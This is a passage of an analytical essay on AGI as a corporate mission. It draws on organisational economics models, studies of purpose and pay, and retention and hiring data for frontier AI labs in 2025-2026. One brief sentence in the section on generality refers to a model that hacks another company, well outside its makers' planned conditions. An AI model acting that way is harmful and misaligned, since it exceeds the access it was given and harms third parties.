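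Researchers can also adopt a goal because of luck or money, which the paper calls the "Goal Lottery". A high score on a popular benchmark brings attention and funding even if it is a poor guide to how well a model works in practice. The paper also notes that the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules written by people.

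"Generality Debt" means relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. An engineer can test a pump under its normal operating conditions, but a system advertised as able to do anything has no normal conditions to test it under.

The paper's last trap is "Normalized Exclusion", or leaving out people and disciplines with a stake in the result. Its example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a failure that continued for more than eight years after people first pointed it out. The paper argues that the goal of AGI makes exclusion worse because its advocates promise a system for everyone, while the cost of compute leaves the decisions to a few companies.

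As a remedy, they want researchers to set many specific goals, involve more people in choosing them and divide compute more evenly among different approaches. Suleyman's medical project would partly meet these recommendations because it has a specific purpose.

### Whether a vague goal is still useful

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out defining AGI better and keeping it as a goal, but they think the term is too closely tied to hype. They suggest supporting and benefiting human beings as the alternative if researchers insist on one overarching goal. This is an odd choice, because it is much vaguer than AGI and close to what OpenAI already promises.

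Their argument is also stronger for a whole field than for one company. A field should try many approaches because most of them may fail, but a company with limited chips has to choose. They accept that a strong shared goal may be crucial for coordinating collective action, such as on climate change, and coordinating people's work is much of what a company does. One or two labs betting everything on AGI would be fine in a varied field, but most of the money may go to companies making the same bet, and Meta and Microsoft have made that more likely.

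A specific goal isn't necessarily a good one, either. Meta can measure very precisely how long people spend on Instagram, and it wants them to spend longer partly because it can then show them more ads. This looks like a Goal Lottery by the paper's own definition.

A vague goal can still help a company rank its projects. Merchant quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement of its partnership with Microsoft, which said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI decided to license some of its technology instead. It did not need an exact definition of AGI to see that a product business would take staff away from building AGI. The goal was less helpful for choosing between kinds of research. In 2016 OpenAI's plans included a household robot, an agent that understood language and another that could play many games, and a researcher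 could have defended any of them as a step towards AGI.

Events since the paper appeared have weakened its case against generality. Even Meta, which judges AI largely by advertising and engagement, now uses language models to interpret every public Reels and feed post on Instagram. Movida, a Brazilian car-rental company, has a Meta agent that handles a whole booking, from choosing a vehicle to payment. Building a general model first and finding uses for it later has turned out to be a good commercial strategy. But the paper's point about testing has become more serious, because a model that hacks another company is acting well outside any conditions its makers planned for.

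The Illusion of Consensus has become harder to deny. In June 2026, Gomez discussed on Newcomer Pod whether AGI had already arrived (episode: *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk*). If informed people cannot agree on whether a company has reached its goal, the goal is not much help in planning the next five years. Changing the word to "superintelligence" does not solve this, because Zuckerberg defined it in 2025 as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", while Suleyman wants systems that excel in particular domains.

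### AGI as a story for investors

Merchant argues that OpenAI used AGI to attract money, researchers and customers before it knew how to run a business. In 2019, an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He answered that "we have no idea". He said he had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return, and he told the laughing audience that he meant it.

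Merchant points to the timing of OpenAI's statements about AGI. It published the Charter in April 2018, two months after announcing Musk's departure, and put AGI in the headline when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In July 2024, as investors grew worried about returns, it introduced a five-level scale of progress whose top level was AI able to do the work of an entire organisation. Merchant thinks this was also a sales pitch, since an executive who hears that AI may soon do everyone's job has a reason to keep paying for today's version.

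The timing is only moderate evidence, because OpenAI needed money so often that almost any discussion of its mission would have fallen near a fundraising round. Merchant records that the announcement of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 did not explicitly mention AGI. That counts against the idea that OpenAI always needed the AGI story to raise money, though by then it had ChatGPT to show investors.

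People can also believe a story that helps them raise money. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman was earnest in 2019, and accepts that many people at OpenAI believe in the risks of AI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI company to promote at the time. Merchant considers sincerity immaterial because the story works as marketing either way. But sincerity affects how a company behaves, since managers who believe in AGI may turn down profitable work that managers who only talk about it would accept.

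Investors probably prefer founders who believe what they say, so the companies that raise the most money may be run by the most confident people, whether or not their confidence is justified. Product-first companies can benefit from this preference too. Daly thinks Zuckerberg's "confident inevitability" helps him persuade shareholders to be patient with enormous bets, and compares the promise of superintelligence to Meta's earlier promises about virtual reality.

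Merchant's doubts about the business itself look much weaker now. He called the long-term bet on generative AI as productivity software "deeply dubious" when OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $3.4 billion and Anthropic expected about $850 million. He also cited an estimate that the industry would need $600 billion a year to justify its investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built large businesses, and more than a million companies use Meta's agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales, so describing AGI as a substitute for a business model is no longer reasonable. But spending has also grown, as Anthropic's compute commitments show, and investors are still paying for much more AI than today's customers have bought.

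## What organisational economics says a shared goal can do

Economists were studying organisations with missions, mostly schools, hospitals, charities and government agencies, long before anyone founded a company to build AGI. They distinguish two benefits that are easy to confuse. Staff who care about a goal get something from the work besides pay, so they may cost less to employ. Staff who share beliefs about how to reach the goal can agree quickly on what to do. A company can have either benefit without the other, and each has drawbacks.

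### Workers who care whether the project succeeds

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) presents a simple model of workers who care about their employer's mission, such as doctors, teachers and researchers. A company hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is also the chance of success, so an effort of 0.6 gives a 60% chance. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort lowers it by more than the last. The company cannot see how hard the worker tries, so it pays a bonus, b, if the project succeeds.

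Success is worth π to the company. If the worker wants to achieve what the employer is pursuing (a mission match), success is also worth θ to the worker. For someone who cares only about money, θ is zero.

The worker therefore gains b + θ from a success and expects e(b + θ) − e²/2 overall. More effort is worthwhile up to e = b + θ, where the added burden equals the added expected gain. For the same bonus, a worker who cares about the mission works harder than one who doesn't.

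The company keeps π − b from a success, so its expected profit is (π − b)(b + θ). A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the company less of the proceeds. If the company values success at least as much as the worker does, its profit is highest at b = (π − θ)/2, and effort is then (π + θ)/2. For each extra unit of value the worker places on success, the company can cut the bonus by half a unit and still get half a unit more effort.

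Suppose π is 0.8 and there is no fixed pay. A worker with no interest in the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and makes an effort of 0.4, and the company's expected profit is 0.16. A worker who values success at 0.4 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but makes an effort of 0.6, and the expected profit rises to 0.36. The job is also worth more to this worker, at 0.18 after subtracting the cost of effort, compared with 0.08 for the other worker.

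### When a rival makes an offer

Suppose another company offers each worker a job worth 0.3. If the bonuses stay the same, the employer has to add 0.12 in fixed pay to keep the matched worker and 0.22 to keep the unmatched one. The mission reduces the extra pay needed to keep a worker but doesn't eliminate it.

Besley and Ghatak show that a company should respond by raising the bonus instead of fixed pay, because a larger bonus also increases effort. For the job to be worth 0.3 to the worker, the bonus (b) plus the value the worker places on the result (θ) has to be about 0.77. The matched worker's θ is 0.4, so their bonus can be 0.4 lower.

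| | No mission match (θ = 0) | Mission match (θ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus before the rival offer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Profit before the rival offer | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Profit after matching the offer with fixed pay | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Bonus that would match the offer by itself | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Profit after matching the offer with that bonus | 0.02 | 0.33 |

If the rival offer is worth more than 0.32, the company without a match can keep its worker only at a loss. For the company with a match, the limit is 0.7.

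In the model, a company has to raise pay when a rival's offer is good enough, however committed its staff are. OpenAI's 2025 pay review is therefore poor evidence of how strong its mission is.

Something similar seems to have happened in American non-profit hospitals. Besley and Ghatak cite research by Bertrand, Hallock and Arnould, who found that the link between top managers' pay and economic performance was weak on average. The link became stronger with the spread of managed care, a form of health insurance that increases competition between hospitals. Besley and Ghatak argue that for-profit employers became more profitable and could offer these managers more, so the non-profits had to set pay more as businesses do.

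### Applying the model to people paid millions

In the model, θ is an amount of money that does not grow with the salary. A researcher who would give up $1 million a year to work on AGI would turn down a rival offering half a million more, but not one offering $20 million more. Real people may differ, since some might give up a fixed share of whatever they could earn, and others might lose interest in extra money once they have plenty. For both groups, the mission could matter even more at very high pay. Besley and Ghatak assume that a worker values every extra dollar equally, so their model does not cover these cases.

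They also assume that the worker has no savings, which poorly describes someone who has spent several years at a frontier lab. A rich worker could accept a low salary in exchange for a large stake in the result, as early employees of start-ups often do. A mission match would still make the project more valuable to the worker and the company together, but the company would no longer need the match to save on bonuses.

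A bigger difficulty is that the model assumes employers know exactly who cares about the mission, whereas almost anyone can say in a job interview that they care about AGI. Modest pay would help sort candidates, since people who only want money would go elsewhere, but a lab that pays millions loses this filter.

Even a sincere researcher will work harder for the mission only if their own effort makes a difference to it. One worker's effort clearly matters in a model with one worker and one project, but a researcher at a company with thousands of employees may care deeply about AGI and still think it will arrive on the same day whether or not they work this weekend. This is one reason to expect a mission to increase effort more in small labs than in large ones.

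θ also depends on the rival employer. Besley and Ghatak allow for several mission-driven employers, and a worker may value success at more than one of them. OpenAI's mission may therefore help it keep staff who get offers from Meta, but hardly help it keep those who get offers from Anthropic.

### The cost of changing direction

A company whose staff care about a mission has a commercial reason to turn down some otherwise profitable work. Suppose the company with a profit of 0.36 could launch a new product that would raise the value of success from 0.8 to 0.9 but lower the worker's θ from 0.4 to 0.2, because the worker did not join to build it. Its profit would fall to about 0.30. The profit of an otherwise identical company whose worker never cared about the mission would rise from 0.16 to about 0.20. Only the second company should launch the product, even if both are run purely for profit.

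The same reasoning applies to changes that would benefit the world. Besley and Ghatak use it to explain why public agencies often resist reform, and say it could apply equally to religious organisations and advocacy groups. If the mission turns out to be a mistake, the people who accepted lower pay to work on it will be the hardest to redirect.

Workers may also worry that their employer will change the mission after they join. Besley and Ghatak suggest that such "mission drift" is a reason to have trustees who protect the mission, and that non-profit status can serve a similar purpose. On this view, OpenAI's non-profit parent and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are partly promises to employees. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. These arrangements should help with recruitment only as far as candidates believe the trustees would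 step in.

### Shared beliefs and shared mistakes

Besley and Ghatak's model has only one worker, so it doesn't cover disagreement between workers. The economist Eric Van den Steen has studied companies whose members may hold different beliefs about the right thing to do. *Culture Clash*, his theory of mergers between companies with different cultures, links shared beliefs to more delegation and less monitoring. A manager who expects staff to make the same choices she would has little reason to watch them. People who share beliefs also coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time lobbying for their own plans, but they experiment less and collect less information.

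To see why, suppose two researchers have enough chips to make the current model design bigger or to try a new design, but not both. Exactly one of these projects will work, and success is worth 1. The researchers could run a pilot study to find out which one, but it would use time and chips worth 0.2.

If both researchers are 90% sure that the bigger model will work, they will skip the pilot, because they expect 0.9 from starting at once and only 0.8 from doing the pilot first. But if one is 90% sure of the bigger model and the other is 90% sure of the new design, each expects only 0.1 from the other's project. Both should then be willing to accept the pilot as a compromise, because it gives them 0.8 whichever project turns out to work.

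The two who agree do better than this if their belief is accurate. They get 0.9 on average if the bigger model really has a 90% chance of working, but only 0.5 if it has a 50% chance. In the second case, neither is likely to notice the problem, because each hears the same opinion from the other. With these numbers, skipping the pilot is better only if the project they favour has more than an 80% chance of working.

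These researchers may all want AGI equally badly, so a shared goal does not guarantee shared beliefs, as DeepSeek's staff found in 2024. A mission may still bring shared beliefs with it. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, shows how they can develop without anyone planning it. Managers select people who think as they do, people choose employers whose views they share, and colleagues learn the same lessons from working together. Someone who thinks today's methods will never lead to AGI is unlikely to apply to a lab spending billions of dollars on them. Anthropic's founders already agreed on the value of more compute when they left OpenAI as a group.

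According to an earlier version of Van den Steen's paper, companies on average invest more in this kind of similarity than an outsider would think they should. The two researchers who agree show how that could happen. They see the pilot as a waste of 0.1, while an outsider who thinks both projects are equally likely to work would expect it to gain them 0.3.

Apparent agreement may also hide private doubts. In *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) analyse how shared beliefs create norms that people enforce even against their own beliefs. For example, a researcher who privately doubts that bigger models are the way forward might still criticise a colleague for proposing something else. They find that such norms are more likely in attractive organisations, and many researchers consider frontier labs very attractive.

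These theories apply to highly paid people more easily than the motivated-worker model does, because they do not depend on pay. A mistake also wastes more resources at a frontier lab, where one shared belief can determine how a huge number of chips are used for months.

### Whether people accept less pay for work they value

It is hard to tell from salaries alone whether people give up money for work they value, because the most able people tend to get both higher pay and more interesting jobs. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) got around this by comparing job offers made to the same person, using data on postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several offers before accepting one. Offers that gave a biologist more room to do science tended to pay less than that biologist's other offers. This was still true when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities, but the result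 depended on comparing offers to the same person.

This is good evidence that scientists will accept lower salaries in exchange for something else, and the method would work very well for studying AI researchers. But the biologists gave up pay for the chance to do science, which a researcher could want without caring about the employer's mission. The salaries they gave up part of were also fairly ordinary.

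Scientists differ greatly in how much pay they would give up for the freedom to publish. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about how much extra pay they would want for an industry job that restricted publishing. Some wanted no extra pay. Those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who valued it mainly for their careers, and abler and better-trained scientists also wanted more. If AI researchers are similar, a lab that offers the freedom to publish may appeal most to the people it most wants to hire. A lab that keeps its research secret has to attract them in some other way, perhaps partly through its mission.

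Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, came closer to testing the appeal of an employer's values. She first posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. She offered workers up to 30 cents for a one-minute task and asked for the lowest amount they would accept. A random draw then set the payment, and only workers who had said they would accept it could do the task, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

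Of the 434 workers, 342 had first read a message about the company's gifts to charity. Those who had read it asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest. This reduction of roughly 12% was only marginally significant. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than others, and the message removed about 6 cents of that difference.

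In the second experiment, a real start-up was hiring for data entry on Elance, a freelancing site. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, compared with $131 among those who had not read the message, so it seemed to lower bids by 44%.

That figure comes from only 79 bidders, and a few very high bids in the group without the message account for much of the gap. When Burbano excluded the highest and lowest 2% of bids and allowed for differences between applicants, the effect shrank from $57 to $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers, so some applicants may have been responding to that.

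The experiments show that people will give up real money after reading a few sentences about an employer's good intentions, but that is no reason to expect an AI researcher with a $10 million offer to accept 44% less. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests that the message worked mainly by making the employer seem trustworthy. Online workers who know nothing about a company have good reason to wonder whether it will treat them fairly, whereas a researcher choosing between OpenAI and Meta can ask friends at both companies and have a lawyer read the contract.

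### NASA's moon goal

In a study of NASA in the 1960s, Carton (2018) found quotations from staff who felt much as the janitor does in a well-known story when he tells President Kennedy that he is not mopping the floors but putting a man on the moon. The study takes its title from the janitor's reply, though the story is apocryphal, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review points out in its account of the study.

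Carton used archives to work out how NASA's leaders achieved this. Aims such as advancing science are inspiring because they are broad and timeless, but those qualities also make it hard for an engineer to see how today's circuit relates to them. Carton found that Kennedy took four steps that strengthened the connection, and that the moon landing served as an intermediate goal. An engineer could see the circuit as part of putting a man on the moon, and the landing as a way of advancing science.

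The goal of building AGI that benefits all of humanity is much more like the goal of advancing science than the goal of landing on the moon. Everyone would know when NASA had landed on the moon, but not everyone would know when a lab had achieved AGI that benefits all of humanity. Carton's findings suggest that a lab needs a more concrete goal between its daily work and AGI. DeepSeek's rule that its next model should first be useful to its own staff is a good candidate, because an engineer can find out within weeks whether a change has helped.

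The study is limited as evidence about AI companies. NASA is a single, famously successful case, and an organisation with an equally clear goal might have failed without being studied. NASA also had little competition for people who wanted to put someone on the moon, since its only serious rival was the Soviet Union, which was not trying to hire its engineers. The case is therefore more useful for understanding how a goal gives meaning to people's daily work than for predicting whether they will stay when a competitor offers them much more money.

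### Purpose and company performance

The largest study, *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019), compares 429 listed American companies using survey answers from 456,666 employees over six years. It measures purpose by whether employees agreed with four statements, such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". It does not rely on mission statements, partly because earlier research had found that the values companies advertise on their websites do not predict their performance.

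Purpose measured in this way was unrelated to financial performance. Gartenberg and colleagues then found two kinds of company with a strong sense of purpose. In one, employees also described a friendly, family-like workplace. In the other, they said management had a clear view of where the company was going and how to get there. Only the companies with both purpose and clarity did better later on, in their accounts and on the stock market. A portfolio of their shares earned up to 7.6% a year more than its level of risk would explain.

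This fits the theory quite well, since people who care about a goal can still waste their effort if they do not know how to pursue it. It is also bad news for any lab that relies on its mission alone. But the study shows only an association, and some other quality of good companies could produce both the clarity and the profits. Van den Steen's theory also predicts stronger cultures in older and more successful companies, so the link between culture and performance may partly reflect success strengthening culture.

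Gartenberg and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the second objection. If success created the sense of purpose, the pattern should be clearest among senior executives and sales staff, whose pay depends most directly on the company's results. The researchers found no relationship for either group, or for hourly workers. The whole effect came from middle managers and salaried professionals.

Frontier researchers are salaried professionals, but their pay may be closer to a senior executive's. IESE Insight, a business school's research publication, suggests that purpose matters in the middle ranks because employees there lack both the stock options of those at the top and the precise job contracts of those at the bottom. If so, an AGI mission probably improves the performance of a lab's ordinary engineers and managers more than that of the few researchers Meta is trying to hire.

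## Does a mission attract and hold researchers?

The usual evidence that a mission holds researchers is Anthropic's retention rate. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely in the case of DeepMind.

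Anthropic does well in these figures, but they don't show that missions in general help labs keep people. DeepMind belongs to an advertising company, and its retention rate was within two percentage points of Anthropic's. OpenAI, the best-known lab with an AGI mission, kept people about as well as Meta did.

### How SignalFire counted

SignalFire's retention rate is the share of people hired at least two years earlier who stayed at the company for two years. Press accounts differ on who was included. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, gives hiring dates between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's wording. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes people hired over the last two years. That can't be right for a two-year rate, because most of those people could not yet have stayed two years.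 Including them would also inflate the rate for any company that had just hired many people, since few employees quit in their first months.

The data came from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often update late. Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles. A count like SignalFire's would probably still have placed them at Anthropic.

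The comparison with Meta is especially rough. LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI staff separately, so the 64% covers the whole company, including salespeople. Meta also cut thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023, and a retention rate does not distinguish layoffs from resignations.

Anthropic was very small when it hired the people in SignalFire's group. If there were 150 of them, a retention rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about six points, so Anthropic's lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance, though its 13-point lead over OpenAI probably isn't.

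DeepMind also had a way of keeping researchers that was unrelated to its mission. Nolan reported that it was enforcing clauses barring some of them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while paying their normal salaries. Because the field moves so fast, a researcher might well stay to avoid spending up to a year out of work.

All four companies did better than most of the industry, where two-year retention averages around 40% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*. Good pay and interesting work may therefore account for much of Anthropic's 80%. The company's lead does seem to last beyond the second year. In a talk covered by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, a recruiter put Anthropic's four-year retention rate at about 66%, without saying which employees this covered. That is consistent with the 80% figure,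 since 64% would remain after four years if 80% stayed through each two-year period.

The new edition of SignalFire's report, published in June, gives no retention rates for individual labs (SignalFire, 2026). It found that the labs' staffing increasingly resembles that of big technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design. It also put yearly turnover among engineers at about 9%. At that rate, 83% would remain after two years, slightly more than at Anthropic in the earlier data. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because the 9% includes engineers who have been in their jobs for many years and are less likely to leave. But the low turnover suggests that when jobs are scarce, many engineers stay in their jobs even without a mission.

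### Arrivals and departures

The eight-to-one ratio is more striking than the retention rates, but differences in size and age can produce a lopsided ratio by themselves. If one lab has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and each loses 2% of them to the other, sixty people move one way and twenty the other. That is a ratio of three to one, although the two groups are equally loyal. SignalFire doesn't make clear whether it adjusted for this. It did say that some of the imbalance was expected, since Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and many people at DeepMind had been there a long time.

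Ratios of hires to losses have a similar problem. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* cites SignalFire figures from August 2025, in which Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) called Meta the best performer and described Anthropic and OpenAI as too small and too young for their retention to be judged fairly.

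A year later Zeki Data, a British company, found much larger gaps. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's estimate that Anthropic gained 22 people for each one it lost in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. Zeki counted only research and advanced engineering staff, about 20,900 people at ten companies, which may explain part of the difference from SignalFire's figures. But the two firms' estimates for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight over roughly the same period, so neither deserves much trust on its own.

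A fast-growing lab will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate, but Zeki's growth figures allow a correction for this. If a lab starts the year with 100 people, hires r people for each one who leaves, and ends the year with g more people, then g/(r − 1) people left. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%, so Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it started with, and OpenAI about 21. The calculation is rough, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025, but growth alone does not seem to explain Anthropic's lead.

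OpenAI also had a mission and fast-rising shares, so these were evidently not enough to match Anthropic at keeping researchers. Some researchers may have left OpenAI because they were committed to its mission. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety when he left for Anthropic in 2024. A company that attracts people with its mission can lose them faster than an ordinary company would if they stop believing it is pursuing that mission.

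### Recruiting for the mission

Anthropic tries to select people who care about its goal. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with Anthropic recruiter Nick Lewis, describes a culture interview that every candidate must take. Lewis says Anthropic is comfortable turning away top candidates who do not feel strongly about the mission. Of the candidates offered a technical job, 88% accept.

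That is a high rate, but Lewis has an interest in advertising it, and it covers only people who had already applied and passed the interview. The acceptance rate for sales and other commercial jobs is even higher, at 95%. That is more likely because Anthropic was a very attractive employer in 2025 than because salespeople care more than researchers about a safe transition to advanced AI.

Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Kanchwala relays this in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, along with an unverified post from a candidate who admitted they would not be happy. The question is sensible, but most people who want the job can guess the right answer, and the reward for giving it has become very large.

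A source told Axios that Dario Amodei was worried about new people joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. He and the other six founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal Anthropic equity, according to Kanchwala. The pledge will cost them a great deal if they keep it, so it is better evidence of commitment than an interview answer. But it doesn't show what motivates the thousands of other people who now work at Anthropic.

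### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta's recruiting drive was the closest thing so far to an experiment on how missions and money influence researchers' choices. Within a few months, this rich, product-first company approached researchers at several labs and offered some of them far more than they were earning. Kahn and Goldman (2026) mention reported packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and even billions, in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

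OpenAI responded with its pay review. Amodei refused to match the offers, saying on a podcast that this would compromise Anthropic's principles of fairness. Jackson reports him saying that an employee should not earn ten times more than an equally talented colleague because Zuckerberg threw a dart and hit their name. He added that several employees had turned Meta down and would not even talk to Zuckerberg. He thought Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, and that this was impossible.

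Some people did accept, including researchers from OpenAI and, reportedly, Pobar and Bakhtin from Anthropic. Altman claimed that none of OpenAI's best people had left, but that depended on his own judgment of who the best were. The newer labs also lost leaders. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, went to Meta later in the year.

Anthropic seems to have lost fewer people to Meta than OpenAI has, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many offers Meta made at each. If Meta made fifty offers at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, two acceptances at Anthropic would be a higher rate than ten at OpenAI. The accounts of refusals also come from people with a stake in the matter. Deedy Das, an investor whose firm has backed Anthropic, wrote in June 2025 that Meta was offering more than $2 million a year and still losing people to OpenAI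 and Anthropic. He had heard of about three such cases that week.

Several of the people Meta hired also soon left. Their departures may be better evidence than the refusals that money wasn't the only motive, because large packages usually pay out over several years and people who leave early give up much of the money. They are weaker evidence that a mission motivated these researchers, who may have disliked their managers or the work. Meta also had trouble keeping researchers before the recruiting drive. By August 2025, only three of the 14 people credited on the 2023 paper introducing its Llama model still worked there, according to Jackson.

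OpenAI had already used money to compete with another lab's mission. In June 2025 Nolan, citing Reuters, described its counteroffers to researchers considering Safe Superintelligence. Some reportedly included retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity. Safe Superintelligence had the purer mission and less money, so some of these researchers were probably willing to earn less there, but OpenAI evidently thought enough money would change their minds.

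### When refusing a bonus pays better

A researcher who turns down a huge bonus to stay at a private company may make more money by staying if the company's share price rises enough. Suppose an Anthropic researcher in August 2025 has $20 million in unvested shares, which she would lose by leaving, and Meta offers her a $50 million signing bonus and otherwise the same pay. At that month's share price, she would gain $30 million by moving.

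Anthropic was then worth $170 billion, according to OODA Loop. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that its shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November 2026, the second day of public trading. With about 13.4 billion shares, the company was worth $1.18 trillion, seven times as much. Her shares would have grown less in value because Anthropic issued new ones to investors in the meantime. If this reduced existing holders' stake by a quarter, her $20 million would have become about $104 million. Refusing would have left her $54 million better off, before tax and ignoring any return from investing the bonus.

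She could not have known this in advance. But suppose she expected Anthropic either to do this well or to fail completely. Refusing would then have been worth more on average if she put the chance of success above 48%, because 48% of $104 million is about $50 million. Many of Anthropic's staff probably thought its chances were at least that good. A cautious person would still have preferred the certain $50 million, so a refusal could also reflect a willingness to take risks.

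The answer depends heavily on how many shares she has.

| Unvested shares, August 2025 | Their value, November 2026 | Gain from refusing $50 million | Chance of success needed to justify refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $10 million | −$40 million | No chance is high enough |
| $20 million | $104 million | $54 million | 48% |
| $40 million | $209 million | $159 million | 24% |

A recent hire with $2 million in shares would have been about $40 million worse off by staying, even with hindsight, so anyone in that position who refused must have cared about something besides money. An early employee's refusal is much weaker evidence of this, although early employees may well be the most devoted to the mission. Amodei did not say how much stock the people who refused to talk to Zuckerberg owned.

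### The moves of 2026

In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its most famous researchers within days. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models and helped invent the transformer, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

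Shazeer was presumably already very rich, so a higher salary is unlikely to have been his main reason for leaving, but that doesn't mean he left for the mission. Axios lists other things that top researchers weigh, including computing power, a company's prospects of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Only the last has much to do with a mission.

Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. They may have moved as much for him as for the company. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop.

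DeepMind's other leavers also went to both mission-driven and product-first companies. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, which is product-first, and 14% to OpenAI.

A change in DeepMind's purpose seems to have driven some people out. A former engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Besley and Ghatak's model would predict this, since people who took a job partly for its mission get less from it when the mission changes. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Three years later its share was only 18.6%, though competitors such as Anthropic and Mistral were also expanding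 there. Current and former staff also blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public.

Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. After Tulloch went to Meta, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Lilian Weng left in the summer. Weng said being a co-founder was harming her health and she wanted a more focused position. She was also reportedly returning to OpenAI, to work on closing the loop.

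A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures had more to do with money than anything else. The researcher also described frustration inside Thinking Machines over the direction of its products, which the company had since resolved. At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to the head of applications instead of the head of research, and Metz was to report to Zoph. Kahn and Goldman suggest the two may have wanted to build products. Safe Superintelligence presents freedom from product work as an attraction, but some researchers apparently want to work on products.

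### Shares, chips and colleagues

Researchers who chose a lab only for its expected share gains would have made many of the same moves as those who chose it for its mission. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Their shares could plausibly multiply in value, while those of Google and Meta, already among the world's most valuable companies, had less room to grow. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that demand for OpenAI's shares had reportedly fallen among investors trading private shares. Money alone would therefore have drawn people from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic, and by 2026 from OpenAI to Anthropic too.

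Equity explains the earlier data less well. SignalFire's retention rates cover 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI was the more successful company and Anthropic's later rise was far from certain. Staying at Anthropic was a bigger risk then, so its 80% retention rate is somewhat better evidence of commitment than the moves of 2026.

A shortage of compute is a good explanation for why researchers left the start-ups. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first large funding round, but Kahn and Goldman think it may still have struggled to get enough chips, because suppliers give priority to the labs that buy the most. A shortage doesn't explain the departures from DeepMind well, because Google makes its own AI chips and depends much less on outside suppliers than its rivals do.

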